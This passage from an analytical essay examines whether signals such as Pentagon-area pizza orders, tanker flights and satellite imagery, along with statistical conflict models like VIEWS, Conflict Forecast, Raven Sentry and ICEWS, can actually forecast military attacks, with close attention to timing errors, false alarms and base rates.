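| 12 June 2025, Israel strikes Iran | 6:59 p.m. | About 8 p.m. | About an hour before |
| 21 June 2025, US strikes Iran | 7:11 p.m. | 6:40 to 7:05 p.m. | 31 minutes after the first bombs |
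| 2–3 January 2026, US captures Maduro | 2:04 a.m. | 1:01 a.m., troops at Maduro's compound | 63 minutes after |

The post of 12 June reporting a huge surge at nearly all the pizza places near the Pentagon did come before the attack. But the attack was Israel's, so the theory holds only if Pentagon staff were staying late for an ally's operation. Other posts that readers took as part of the same warning came after the attack began. According to Al-Monitor (2025), the post about the quiet bar came three hours after the first one, when Israeli bombs had been falling for about two hours. The Daily Beast (2025) described "extremely high levels of traffic" leading up to the strike, but that phrase matches a post that Fox News (2025) dates to about 11 p.m., after the strike had begun.

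The timing was worse nine days later, when the account posted about a Papa Johns near the Pentagon six minutes after US forces had finished bombing Iran's nuclear sites. MEAWW's *Surge in pizza orders at Papa Johns near Pentagon* reproduces the post, which gives its time as 7:11 p.m. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters the next morning that US forces had hit all three sites between 6:40 and 7:05 p.m. (Iran Watch, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2025). The bombers had taken off around midnight, about nineteen hours before the post. The post did come less than an hour before President Trump announced the strikes, which seems to be why some outlets wrongly reported that it preceded the bombing. OutKick's *Major Pizza Order Surge Near Pentagon May Have Tipped Off Media* suggested that the account had predicted the attack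 about an hour before it happened, and Washingtonian put the bombing "hours later".

For the Maduro raid, NDTV (2026) quotes posts that reported a surge at a late-night pizzeria at 2:04 a.m., still high at 3:05 and gone by 3:44. According to the official times in Fortune (2026), Trump approved the operation at 10:46 p.m. and troops reached the compound at 1:01 a.m., about an hour before the reported surge. The Asia Business Daily's *Orders" Flooded In at 2 A.M* instead placed the surge about an hour before the operation, possibly because Caracas is an hour ahead of Washington. Borbon, in *Pentagon pizza orders surge as US launches strikes on Venezuela*, called the timing closely aligned but also reported that the strikes had begun an hour earlier.

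A surge after an attack could still be real, since staff may come in when an operation is under way. The person running the account may also check the shops more carefully once news of explosions spreads, which would make posts cluster around attacks even if the shops were no busier than usual. The posts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a surge that follows an attack gives no warning of it in either case.

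Secrecy also weakens the theory. Caine said that "very few people in Washington" knew the timing or nature of the June operation. A planner who wanted surprise would try to avoid having offices full of people working late, and could also fake that activity. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth joked in February 2026 that he had thought about ordering pizzas on random nights to confuse anyone watching.

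Older claims are harder to check. The New Arab lists surges before the 1989 invasion of Panama, the 1991 Gulf War, Iranian missile attacks on Israel in 2024 and the killings of the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah. The list contains attacks by three countries, and some of the targets were individuals. When so many kinds of event count as a success, one will usually happen soon after a busy evening. In 2025 Zenobia Homan, who studies security at King's College London, asked how often spikes have nothing to do with geopolitics.

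### Flights, ships, orbits and traffic

Indicators such as tanker flights are more plausibly linked to an attack than pizza orders are, because bombers need tankers. But the best-known examples are mostly single cases that observers noticed because an attack followed.

| Indicator | Attacks in the sample | False alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy pizza shops near the Pentagon | 2 (Iran 2025, Venezuela 2026) | Not counted | No rise found beforehand |
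| Tanker flights on public trackers | 1 (US strikes on Iran, June 2025) | Not counted | About six days |
| Warships gathering | 1 (Venezuela 2026) | Not counted | About seven weeks |
| Unusual orbits of Russian satellites | 1 (Ukraine 2022) | No comparison period outside the training data | Not established |
| Traffic on online maps | 1 (Ukraine 2022) | Not counted | Hours |

The lead times are less impressive than they look because they come from choosing the attack first and then searching backwards for the earliest sign. Tankers also cross the Atlantic in some weeks without an attack.

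Satellite counts of vehicles, night-time lights, and the interference that military radars leave in radar images could serve as indicators too, but each would need a false-alarm rate before anyone could turn it into a probability. There is good reason to measure these rates, because Kushwaha and colleagues conclude that progress in predicting conflict may depend much more on finding new indicators than on extracting the tiny signal from the common ones.

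### Seeing a build-up and forecasting an attack

Automated image analysis has made build-ups much easier to see. Until recently, a satellite stored its pictures and sent them down in the order it took them, so an urgent one could wait behind thousands of pictures of empty sea. *EARTHSIGHT* (Erol, Lee and Mahajan, 2025) describes software that examines images on board and sends the important ones first. Users can, for example, request cloud-free pictures of military ships and set their priority. In simulations, the time within which nine in ten images arrived fell from 51 minutes to 21.

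Erol and colleagues tolerate some false positives because sending down an unimportant image does less harm than delaying a critical one. That is sensible for detection, but a false positive here means an image with no warship in it. An image that does contain a warship counts as correct whether or not the ship is going to war.

The Venezuela case shows that detecting a military buildup faster may add little to a forecast. The US built up its forces in the region for several months, and the largest arrival, the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford and its escorts, came in mid-November 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The ships could be found without software, and Trump said at the press conference after the raid that the Venezuelans "knew we had many ships out in the sea" (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela*, 2026).

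The warships off the coast also had other missions. Trump spoke of attacks on boats that he said carried drugs and of an embargo on Venezuelan oil. Either could explain the ships' presence even if no raid was coming.

The date was the hard part to forecast. Caine said the force was ready in early December and then waited for the right conditions. Defense One, citing ABC News, reports that planners considered Christmas Day but postponed the operation while US forces bombed targets in Nigeria. Trump said he then waited another four days, and Caine said the weather cleared just enough on the last night. Even an outsider who knew where every ship was would have had to forecast the weather over Caracas to predict the date.

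Weekly warnings of an attack within seven days, starting when the carrier arrived, would have been wrong about six times and right on the seventh, a precision of roughly 14%. A single warning covering two months would have been correct but would have given the Venezuelans little new information.

Faster image delivery could matter more in the last few hours. Troops reached the compound two and a quarter hours after Trump gave the order, and in that time more than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases on land and at sea. Receiving an image after 21 minutes instead of 51 would help significantly. But the observer would also need a satellite over one of those bases at the right moment, at night, and a good idea of normal traffic there.

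### What MizarVision and its rivals have shown

Commercial tracking companies make stronger claims. MizarVision, founded in 2021 in Hangzhou, China, uses AI to catalogue aircraft, ships and missile defences at US bases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes images attributed to the company that circulated on social media before the US and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The images showed two carrier groups on the move and the numbers and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. MizarVision also says on its website that it tracked the US escalation before the Maduro raid "months in advance".

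MizarVision's claim may well be true, but it is about detection. The ships were in the Caribbean for months. None of the company's claims quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer gives a probability of an attack by a particular date, so they cannot be scored as forecasts. Someone who expected Trump to settle for a blockade could have cited the same images just as reasonably. MizarVision does not disclose its data sources or clients, and it did not answer the newspaper's questions.

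Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou firm, says that in a few days around the start of February 2026 it identified more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft and recorded over 100,000 movements. These are counts of observed activity, not forecasts. The firm also published what it called a recording of two B-2 bombers talking to each other during the opening attacks on Iran, then deleted it. US officials and former intelligence analysts doubt that Chinese firms can intercept such communications.

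Analysts interviewed by the newspaper noted that the Maduro raid had surprised Beijing, and suspected that the firms were overstating their capabilities. The surprise is only modest evidence against the firms, because Chinese officials may not have used their data, or may have known exactly where the ships were and judged that Trump was bluffing, which would have been a reasonable guess under Fearon's theory.

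MizarVision's dated images would be better test material than its website. Researchers could collect all its posts, including those about places that were not attacked, and check how often an attack followed a reported build-up. They would face the same problem as the blogger with the pizza posts, because a company that wants attention has reason to publish most when war already looks likely.

### A test that would settle the matter

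Testing an indicator fairly requires recording it all the time, including when nothing looks unusual. For the pizza theory, a program could save, every hour, Google's reading of how busy each shop is, along with readings for similar shops far from any military building. Satellite companies' archives already include the quiet days. A researcher could count tankers in Planet's airfield images over several past years, choose a warning threshold from the earlier years, and test it unchanged on the later ones.

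It is practical to run automated forecasting continuously. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries, day and night, from tweets, news, blogs and economic data. The system was easier to evaluate because protests are far more common than wars, but the same procedure would apply to wars.

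The quiet periods used in a test need to be chosen carefully. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) addresses the same problem for politically motivated attacks that flood websites with traffic until they fail. Its twenty test events included real attacks, internet failures from natural causes such as earthquakes, and periods when people talked online about an attack that never succeeded. A military version would include invasions, large exercises, and crises that ended peacefully. A tanker count is most likely to give a wrong forecast for the exercises and peaceful crises.

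A test set built this way can show how much more often the sign appears before attacks than at other times. It cannot give precision directly, because the researchers choose how many quiet cases to include, but an analyst can estimate precision by combining that ratio with a base rate, as in the earlier example where an alert multiplied the odds by 18.

Tests also need to limit how early a signal can appear and still count as a warning. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) recorded 117 open-source signals that appeared on or before the day of a cyberattack. The median signal appeared 23 days before the attack, and 20 appeared on the day itself. The longest lead times overstate the warning available, because they can include reports that few operators would have called warnings at the time. One signal for the 2021 attack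 on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, was a report, published 270 days earlier, that the criminal group responsible had emerged.

To test activity indicators against military operations, researchers would have to write down beforehand which countries and kinds of attack count, what reading triggers an alert, and how many days each alert covers. The system would then post every alert publicly with a time stamp, in a place where the system's owner could not edit or delete it.

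Two years of data could be enough for such a test to distinguish a useful signal from luck, provided the operations are independent of one another. Suppose the US begins four separate operations a year, each alert covers the following day, and the system raises an alert on 5% of days. If its alerts were random, it would have about a 0.6% chance of catching three or more of the eight operations in two years. If it caught half of all operations on average, that chance would be about 86%. Repeated strikes in the same crisis would provide less information than the same number of independent operations.

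Even if the system passed the test, its alerts would not be reliable enough to act on alone. It would raise about 18 false alarms a year and catch two operations, so about one alert in ten would be right. A forecaster without the indicator might do better by reading the news.

On 18 and 19 September 2026, the pizza trackers reported surges near the Pentagon. Internet users linked them to possible US strikes on the Houthis, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (*Pentagon "Pizza Index" Soars*, 2026). On the 19th, US embassies in at least ten Middle Eastern countries issued security alerts, and Trump cut short a stay at Camp David, where CNN reported he had reviewed options for such strikes. Anyone who had seen this news would have thought an attack more likely even without the pizza data. The test should therefore compare forecasts made from the news alone with forecasts made from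 the news plus the indicator, and credit the indicator only with the difference in accuracy.

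## Statistical conflict models: past data and forecasts published in advance

Statistical conflict models have a longer record of checked forecasts than satellite counts or pizza posts. They estimate the risk or scale of violence mainly from records of past fighting, and several research teams publish their estimates in advance. The three best-known models don't count tankers or troops, so their results show how well a forecaster can do without movement data, which gives a baseline for judging pattern-of-life analysis.

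### How the models work

A statistical conflict model divides the world into units and makes a forecast for each one. The usual unit is a country-month, such as Kenya in March 2023. Some models use grid cells half a degree on each side, or about 55 kilometres near the equator. Researchers build a table with one row per unit, listing the information available at the time and what happened afterwards. Software finds patterns that link the two, then applies them to the newest rows, whose outcomes aren't yet known.

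Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh run Conflict Forecast with colleagues. CAST, the Conflict Alert System, belongs to ACLED, a non-profit in Wisconsin that pays about 150 researchers to record violent events around the world.

| System | What it forecasts | How far ahead | Main inputs |
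|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Deaths in conflicts that involve a government, by country and, in Africa and the Middle East, by grid cell | Up to three years | Past violence, economy and society, climate, geography, political institutions |
| Conflict Forecast | Chance of an outbreak and number of deaths, by country; chance of any death, by grid cell | 3 or 12 months | Past violence, news articles, population |
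| CAST | Number of battles, attacks on civilians and bombings | Up to six months | Past violent events, plus indicators such as infant mortality and peace talks |

*Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) explains how Conflict Forecast works. The researchers start with about five million articles published since 1989 by the New York Times, the Economist and three news aggregators, and assign each article to a country and a month. A topic model then sorts words that tend to appear together into 15 topics, one of which might contain "economy", "inflation" and "investment". The researchers don't tell the software which topics are signs of war. For each country they calculate the share of the news that each topic takes up, counting an article at 80% of its original weight after one month and about half after three.

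The topic shares and the country's record of violence go into a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in fighting in the past six months, and is built from a different random part of the data.

Mueller and colleagues test the model on the period from 2010 to 2023. For each forecast, they train it only on outcomes up to the forecast date, predict the next 3 or 12 months, then move forward one month and repeat. Only the forecasts since July 2021, when the website opened, were made in advance. The earlier ones are careful reconstructions. The researchers also chose some of the model's settings by checking results from roughly the first five years of the test, which may make the model look slightly better than it is.

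### Why recent violence carries most of the weight

Countries that have just stopped fighting often start again. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) uses the lowest possible threshold for onset, a month with at least one death from armed conflict after a month with none, and counts 2,112 onsets. The monthly risk that violence resumes is close to 40% immediately after it ends, about 0.5% after two years of peace, and 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the previous violence, so a model that tracks only months since the last death can identify most of the places where fighting will start.

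Adding other inputs to data on past violence improves forecasts little. HydraNet, the model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), learns only from where and when past violence happened. It forecast all three kinds of violence tested better than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used inputs such as geography and protests. The comparison used average precision, which combines a model's precision at every level of recall. VIEWS has changed since 2020, so HydraNet might not beat the current version. But the result agrees with Chadefaux and Schincariol's finding that background data barely improved forecasts based on recent deaths.

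The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than the data. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), a thesis that rebuilt statistical conflict models from public data, tried three machine-learning methods and found that open models could match or slightly beat closed ones.

Models that rely heavily on the recent past produce forecasts that resemble it. *The geometry of conflict* compares a VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 with the previous year's deaths, and the forecast looks like a blurred copy of them. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, but only 7 cells had that many. ShapeFinder, a model that finds past sequences of violence similar to the current one and averages what came next, predicted 8 such cells. This is one border in one half-year, and the number of cells doesn't show whether ShapeFinder picked the right ones.

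According to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), VIEWS identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. It is hard to judge how good that is without knowing how many the previous year's list would have gotten right. Every country in the top ten that VIEWS forecast for 2026 had already seen fighting in 2025. Iran was not in the top ten, and US and Israeli strikes on it began on 28 February 2026. The list doesn't show what risk VIEWS gave to Iran, so Iran's absence is weak evidence of a failure.

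The same forecast put deaths in Ukraine at 28,300 in 2026, less than half the 59,600 already recorded in 2025. VIEWS's central estimate is an average over possible futures, including one in which the war ends, so it is not a prediction that the war would become half as deadly. If there were an even chance of peace and of another year with 60,000 deaths, the average would be 30,000, even though neither future would produce that number.

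Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, also thinks past conflict is the best predictor of conflict, according to a paraphrase in The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). The article gives the example of Ceará, a Brazilian state where rival criminal factions had been fighting. CAST correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings there in July 2023. That is impressive for one place and month, but the example was selected from a very large number of forecasts, so it doesn't measure CAST's overall accuracy.

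### Outbreaks after a long peace

Mueller and Rauh call forecasting an outbreak in a country without recent violence the "hard problem" of conflict prediction, and Conflict Forecast's results suggest the name is fair. Its model for armed conflict forecasts whether an onset will occur within 12 months. An onset is a month with at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants, which is 20 deaths in a country of 40 million.

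Across all onsets, Mueller and colleagues report precision above 80% at a recall of just over 50%. For onsets after more than five years of peace, they report precision of about 20% at a recall of 20%.

Suppose researchers make 1,000 one-year forecasts for countries with long records of peace, and outbreaks follow in 30 cases. A model with 20% precision and 20% recall would issue 30 warnings. Six would be right, 24 would be false alarms, and another 24 outbreaks would come without a warning. Picking 30 cases at random would catch about one outbreak. The model's warnings could help an aid agency decide where to send mediators, but a general would need much more accurate warnings before moving an army.

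News text helps most with these difficult cases. A version of Conflict Forecast that uses only news performs much worse than the full model on all onsets. It does relatively much better after a long peace, and can beat the full model for the few highest-risk warnings. Mueller and Rauh traced this to the model's decision trees, which split first on past violence and rely more on news topics in the lower branches, where past violence provides no further information.

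News about subjects other than violence also helps the model predict outbreaks. Coverage of trade, business and economics is associated with lower risk, and part of the model's predictive power comes from topics that take up less of the news before an outbreak. Prices for 60 commodities did not forecast conflict well, although economists have found that changes in these prices help to cause it. According to Mueller and colleagues, their own work and a 2014 study by Chadefaux showed that news text can provide warnings in close to real time and predict outbreaks in previously peaceful countries.

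The news-only model's sensitivity leads to false alarms. Mueller and colleagues separately tested whether the models could predict a country's move to a higher or lower band of violence in the next three months.

| | News only | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,345 escalations caught | 82% | 71% |
| Share of 1,201 de-escalations caught | 19% | 7% |
| Share of 21,344 cases without a change that the model got right | 52% | 87% |

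The news-only model forecast a change in about 10,200 cases where none occurred, or roughly nine for each escalation it correctly forecast. The full model did so in about 2,800 cases, or three for each one it correctly forecast. Neither was good at forecasting that a war was about to de-escalate.

Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only where fighting has already begun. He considers all models unreliable for forecasting new conflicts and thinks the data often miss what triggers them. For example, growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people see it.

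### Wars between states

Mueller and colleagues state that Conflict Forecast predicts political violence and internal conflict, not invasions of one country by another. Its precision and recall, including the 20% precision for outbreaks after a long peace, therefore don't measure how well it would forecast a US strike on Iran or a Russian attack on Ukraine, the kind of attack that satellites are best placed to detect.

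*Catching the trigger*, from the Dutch think-tank HCSS, models wars between states using event data that software extracts from reports. Half of its 9,736 cases are conflicts and half are peaceful, and 830, or about one in twelve, are onsets. Researchers often balance a dataset like this because an algorithm learns little from cases that are almost all peaceful. But a model's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be far higher on such a dataset than in the real world. A model that caught 80% of onsets and gave a false alarm in 10% of other cases would have a precision of 43% on this dataset. Among real pairs of countries in 2025, when at most one in 2,600 began fighting, its precision would be 0.3%.

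### The competitions

Researchers who test a model on past data know what happened, so there is always some doubt about whether they built that knowledge into the model. The VIEWS team has twice removed this doubt by asking other teams to submit forecasts before the events occurred.

In the first competition, teams had until the end of September 2020 to forecast how the number of deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War*, report that models could forecast changes better than a simple baseline, and that the average of all the entries was significantly better than the typical entry. Models that captured how violence recurs and clusters in space did particularly well, even with few inputs.

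In a later, less positive summary, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, the organisers (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) write that a model that always forecast "no change" beat most of the entries on common measures, and that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. This is compatible with the earlier account, since a few entries did beat the baseline. But a model that beats the typical entry may still do worse than "no change".

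For the second competition, 13 teams submitted 24 entries. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast the number of deaths in conflicts involving a government for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers asked for a full range of possible outcomes with probabilities, because governments and aid agencies want to know about a small risk of a catastrophe as well as the most likely outcome, which is usually no deaths. About 87% of country-months have none, and in grid cells the share is 99%.

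The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to quantities. Lower scores are better. The score for a single-number forecast is the number of deaths it was off by, while the score for a range depends on how much probability the forecast puts close to the true number.

Like the Brier score, the continuous ranked probability score gives little credit for warning of rare events such as the start of a war. Lower scores are better. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of 100 deaths next month and otherwise will have none. Someone who always forecasts zero scores 0 if the month is quiet and 100 if it is violent, an average of 10. Someone who forecasts the correct odds scores 1 in a quiet month and 81 in a violent one, an average of 9. If the chance of violence is only 1%, the averages are 1 and 0.99, so knowing the exact risk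 barely improves the score.

Hegre and colleagues tested simple benchmarks on data from 2018 to 2023. One, called Conflictology, treats a country's past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes for the coming month.

| Benchmark (country level) | 2019 | 2022 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 56.8 |
| The last known month repeats | 9.5 | 131.0 | 158.2 |
| Conflictology | 9.2 | 124.0 | 49.4 |
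| The same odds for every country, from 20 years of world data | 22.5 | 120.3 | 56.2 |

In 2019, when wars mostly continued as before, Conflictology's error was 60% smaller than that of a forecast of no deaths anywhere. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its error was slightly larger than that of the no-deaths forecast, probably because it carried forward fighting in Afghanistan and Yemen that had since died down. The benchmark that gave every country, including Ukraine, the same odds of war did best of the four that year.

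Sudden ends to fighting also cause large forecast errors. In 2023, a forecast that repeated the death count from the last known month scored 679, more than twelve times worse than a forecast of no deaths. This is probably because of Ethiopia, where extremely heavy fighting in October 2022, the last month in the data, was followed by a truce in November.

PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, Conflictology also ranked ahead of all the entries on the real forecasts, at both the country and the grid-cell level. A team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had based its entry on the same idea before the organisers adopted it as a benchmark. The closest competitor at country level was the model in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which sorts countries into states of conflict and estimates the chance of moving from one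 to another.

The ranking is interim. At least four months of the forecast year remained, so the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 did not affect it. The period also favored a benchmark that assumes recent levels of violence will continue. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which uses a slightly later test year of August 2024 to July 2025, reports the most deaths in Ukraine (57,166) and in Israel and Palestine (17,427), where wars were already under way.

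Conflictology, which leads the rankings, cannot forecast the start of a new war. It draws only on the past 12 months, so if a country had no deaths in that time, it gives no chance of any deaths. The Markov model can in principle give a peaceful country some chance of war, but the scoring barely rewards this. The competition is therefore good evidence that sophisticated models struggle to improve on recent history when they forecast deaths, but poor evidence about which of them is best at forecasting onset.

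### Whether movement data would help

This research has come closest to testing satellite data in a study of conflict size. Kushwaha and colleagues grouped violent events in Africa into 5,659 chains and described each chain with 22 background indicators, including night-time lights, roads, rainfall and income. They used these indicators to sort the conflicts into three fairly clear types, then measured how much knowing a conflict's type reduced the uncertainty about its size. The uncertainty was about 1.3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and knowing the type removed less than 0.1 bits. A random forest that used the indicators directly did little better.

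That is strong evidence that the usual background data are a poor guide to how large a conflict will be, but weak evidence about activity indicators. The study recorded only whether each indicator was typically low, middling or high over a whole conflict, so its data would not show a sudden change in the lights at an army headquarters. It also covered only conflicts that had already started.

The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is adding images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras to a "prediction hub" for Germany's defence ministry, to find clues in traffic, street life and the behaviour of protesters, according to The Economist. There is no reason to assume that the images help until someone compares the hub's forecasts with and without them. None of the studies described here found that satellite or activity data improved a forecast of onset, mainly because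 none of them tested data that changes from day to day.

The tests show that recent violence is the best guide to the next few months wherever there has been fighting. News improves forecasts somewhat over 3 to 12 months in countries that have been peaceful for years. Background data add little to either kind of forecast. Movement data should be most useful over days or weeks, a period that monthly models barely cover.

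The US tankers of June 2025, for example, gave about six days' warning of the attack on 21 June. Conflict Forecast updates its news-only forecasts in the first week of each month and its full forecasts after the 20th, when new data on deaths come out. Even if it had covered attacks between states and counted tankers, it could not have used the signal until about the time of the attack. In the VIEWS competition, teams' data ended three months before the first month they had to forecast.

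Adding a column of tanker counts to a monthly model would therefore be a poor test. It might be better to use the statistical model to set the starting odds and the movement data to update them. Suppose a country that has long been at peace has a 3% chance of an outbreak within a year, or about 0.06% in any week. An alert from the hypothetical system in the earlier calculation, which multiplies the odds by 18, would raise the weekly chance to about 1%. If a model as good as Conflict Forecast had already listed the country as a 20% risk, the weekly chance would start at about 0.4%, and the same alert would raise it to about 7%.

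This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent, but newspapers report on tanker flights, so the true figure would probably be lower than 7%. Both signals would also need to work for the same kind of conflict. At present, the best-tested models forecast mainly civil wars, while tanker counts are relevant mainly to air campaigns by a few rich countries.

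## Warning systems in military use

Unlike any of the monthly conflict models, Raven Sentry, the warning system that US forces used in Afghanistan, combined frequent satellite images with a model trained on past attacks. Officers acted on its alerts during the war. The fullest public account is by Spahr, a US Army colonel who was chief of staff for intelligence at NATO's headquarters in Kabul from July 2019 to July 2020. He took part in the project but left three months before the system began running full-time, so his knowledge of its later performance must come from colleagues and documents.

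### How Raven Sentry worked

In 2019 the US was preparing to leave Afghanistan. Its network of informers was shrinking along with its forces, surveillance aircraft were moving to other regions, and fewer analysts remained to read the incoming intelligence. Insurgents took advantage by attacking the government's district and provincial centres. The intelligence staff wanted software that would help the remaining analysts focus on the centres most at risk.

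They gathered data specialists at the special operations headquarters, in an office nicknamed the "nerd locker", and hired engineers from Silicon Valley. The engineers had no security clearances, so the team used only unclassified data. Using unclassified data also let the team share the results with Afghan forces.

The team began by listing what usually happened before an attack. One analyst had built templates of insurgent attacks with Lester Grau of the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, using patterns that went back to the Soviet war of the 1980s. Some recent attacks matched Soviet-era ones in place, time of year and weapons. Other signs included markets closing early and people staying away from mosques. Afghan officers added signs that outsiders would have missed.

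To train the software, the team next searched press databases for past attacks on district and provincial centres, reasoning that commercial satellites would probably have captured any attack big enough to make the news. For each attack, analysts went back several weeks and collected images and social media posts about nearby mosques, religious schools, meeting places and infiltration routes. They then labelled the parts of each event by hand and recorded locations in squares one kilometre across.

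This procedure starts from attacks, and Spahr describes no matching collection of weeks in which the same signs appeared but no attack followed. The software needed some record of ordinary activity to recognise an anomaly, but a model trained on few uneventful weeks can't learn how often a meeting place gets busy without an attack following.

The finished system monitored 17 commercial sources of location data, along with news reports and maps. Satellite images were more useful than social media, which was inconsistent and imprecise. The software also raised or lowered its risk scores according to conditions that insurgents favoured, although these were not themselves signs of an attack. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40°F (about 4°C), less than 30% of the moon was lit and it was not raining.

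When the combined risk crossed a threshold, analysts reviewed the result and included it in a weekly report. The report named the centres at greater risk, gave a range of dates and marked the square kilometre where the unusual activity had occurred. Analysts compared the report with other intelligence, such as classified images and intercepted communications. Commanders could then send surveillance or strike aircraft to the area. The aim was to provide at least 48 hours' notice.

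Spahr's main example is a warning that insurgents would probably attack the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. He does not say whether they did.

### What the 70% might mean

In October 2020 analysts judged that Raven Sentry had reached "approximately 70 percent accuracy", and it began running full-time. Spahr does not define accuracy, so the figure is not enough to tell whether the system was useful.

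If the figure was precision, attacks followed seven in ten warnings. That is less remarkable than it would be in a peaceful country, because the warnings concerned centres in the middle of a war, and Spahr writes that insurgent violence was above its usual level for most of late 2019 and 2020. A warning could also cover twelve days, so someone picking dates at random would sometimes have been right. The table assumes that attacks on a centre occur at random around an average rate.

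| Average gap between attacks on a centre | Chance that a random 12-day window contains an attack |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% |
| 2 months | 18% |
| 1 month | 33% |
| 2 weeks | 58% |

A precision of 70% would be strong evidence of forecasting skill if insurgents attacked a centre twice a year, but very weak evidence if they attacked it every fortnight.

If the 70% was recall, the system caught seven in ten attacks, but the figure doesn't show how many warnings that took. Warning every centre on a random 70% of days would catch the same share. The team tuned the system to accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, as in cancer screening, which suggests that false alarms were common.

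If the 70% figure was the share of all forecasts that were correct, including forecasts of quiet, it could be poor. At a typical centre, with attacks in one week out of twenty, a system that never warned would be right 95% of the time.

Spahr gives only one count, from testing, when the model showed "sensitivity and alignment" to more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, in most cases more than 48 hours ahead. This seems to measure recall, because the count includes only attacks. He doesn't say how many attacks the model missed, how many false alarms it raised, or whether the team had kept these attacks out of the training data.

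The evidence comparing the software with people is just as weak. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* reports Spahr's view that human analysts were about as accurate and that the software worked "just at a much higher rate of speed". He gives no score for the analysts. Suppose the analysts and the software had each tried to forecast the same 41 attacks and each had caught 29, or about 70%. With so few attacks, the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, so a large difference in skill could go unnoticed.

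The claim about speed is easier to believe, because the software could go through terabytes of images that a shrinking staff had no time to open. Equal accuracy with less labour was useful to a headquarters that was losing analysts. But this result is weaker evidence that automated pattern-of-life analysis can match human forecasters on its own, because experienced soldiers chose the signs and examples it used, and other analysts checked every warning.

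The Raven Sentry experiment ended with the war in August 2021, after about ten months of full-time use. It had forecast attacks on a limited set of known targets by an enemy who was already fighting. It did not cover the harder problem of forecasting the start of a war.

### ICEWS

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) was designed to forecast the start of crises, among other things. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, created it in 2007. When Lockheed Martin (2007) announced a $1.3 million contract for the first phase, it promised to forecast political crises with more than 80% accuracy.

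*Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes the part of the system built at Duke University. Every month its models forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis up to three months ahead in 29 countries in and around Asia and the Pacific. Software read news stories from more than 200 sources and recorded who had done what to whom. Graders judged over 70% of its records correct, against about 80% for human coders at their best. The models also used data on elections, trade, refugees and politically excluded ethnic groups, but no satellite data.

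The US Pacific and Southern Commands tried the system in 2010 and 2011. Ward and colleagues report how well the models scored, but not whether officers who used them forecast any better.

On data held back from training, the models had Brier scores between 0.03 and 0.08. Those scores are low, but many of the crises were long-running, and the paper does not compare the models with a forecast that next month will be like this month. Combining the five models into one probability of any crisis worsened the score to 0.10. The formula treats the five kinds of event as independent, so five risks of 25% become a 76% chance of at least one event. If an insurgency and a rebellion are often the same war, the true chance is much lower. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the combined forecast predicts too many crises.

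Ward and colleagues also ran a stricter test, training the insurgency model on data up to 2010 and forecasting January to March 2011. The model gave the highest risks to India and the Philippines, where Maoist insurgencies were already under way. Bangladesh, Laos, Indonesia and Nepal also scored high, though none had an insurgency by the project's definition. The researchers counted only Nepal as a real false alarm, because the other three had seen some insurgent incidents. Thai and Cambodian troops began fighting over their border that February, but the test covered only insurgency, so it could not show whether the international-crisis model had anticipated the clash.

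The results of a later, worldwide version of the model show how much a score depends on what is counted. *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on the Duke team's blog, Predictive Heuristics, reports that the model correctly forecast 199 of 286 conflict "onsets" and raised 33 false alarms in 1,781 other cases.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all 2,067 cases the model got right | 94% |
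| Share a forecaster who never warned would get right | 86% |
| Precision | 86% |
| Recall | 70% |
| New civil wars to which the model gave more than a 50% chance | 0 of 4 |

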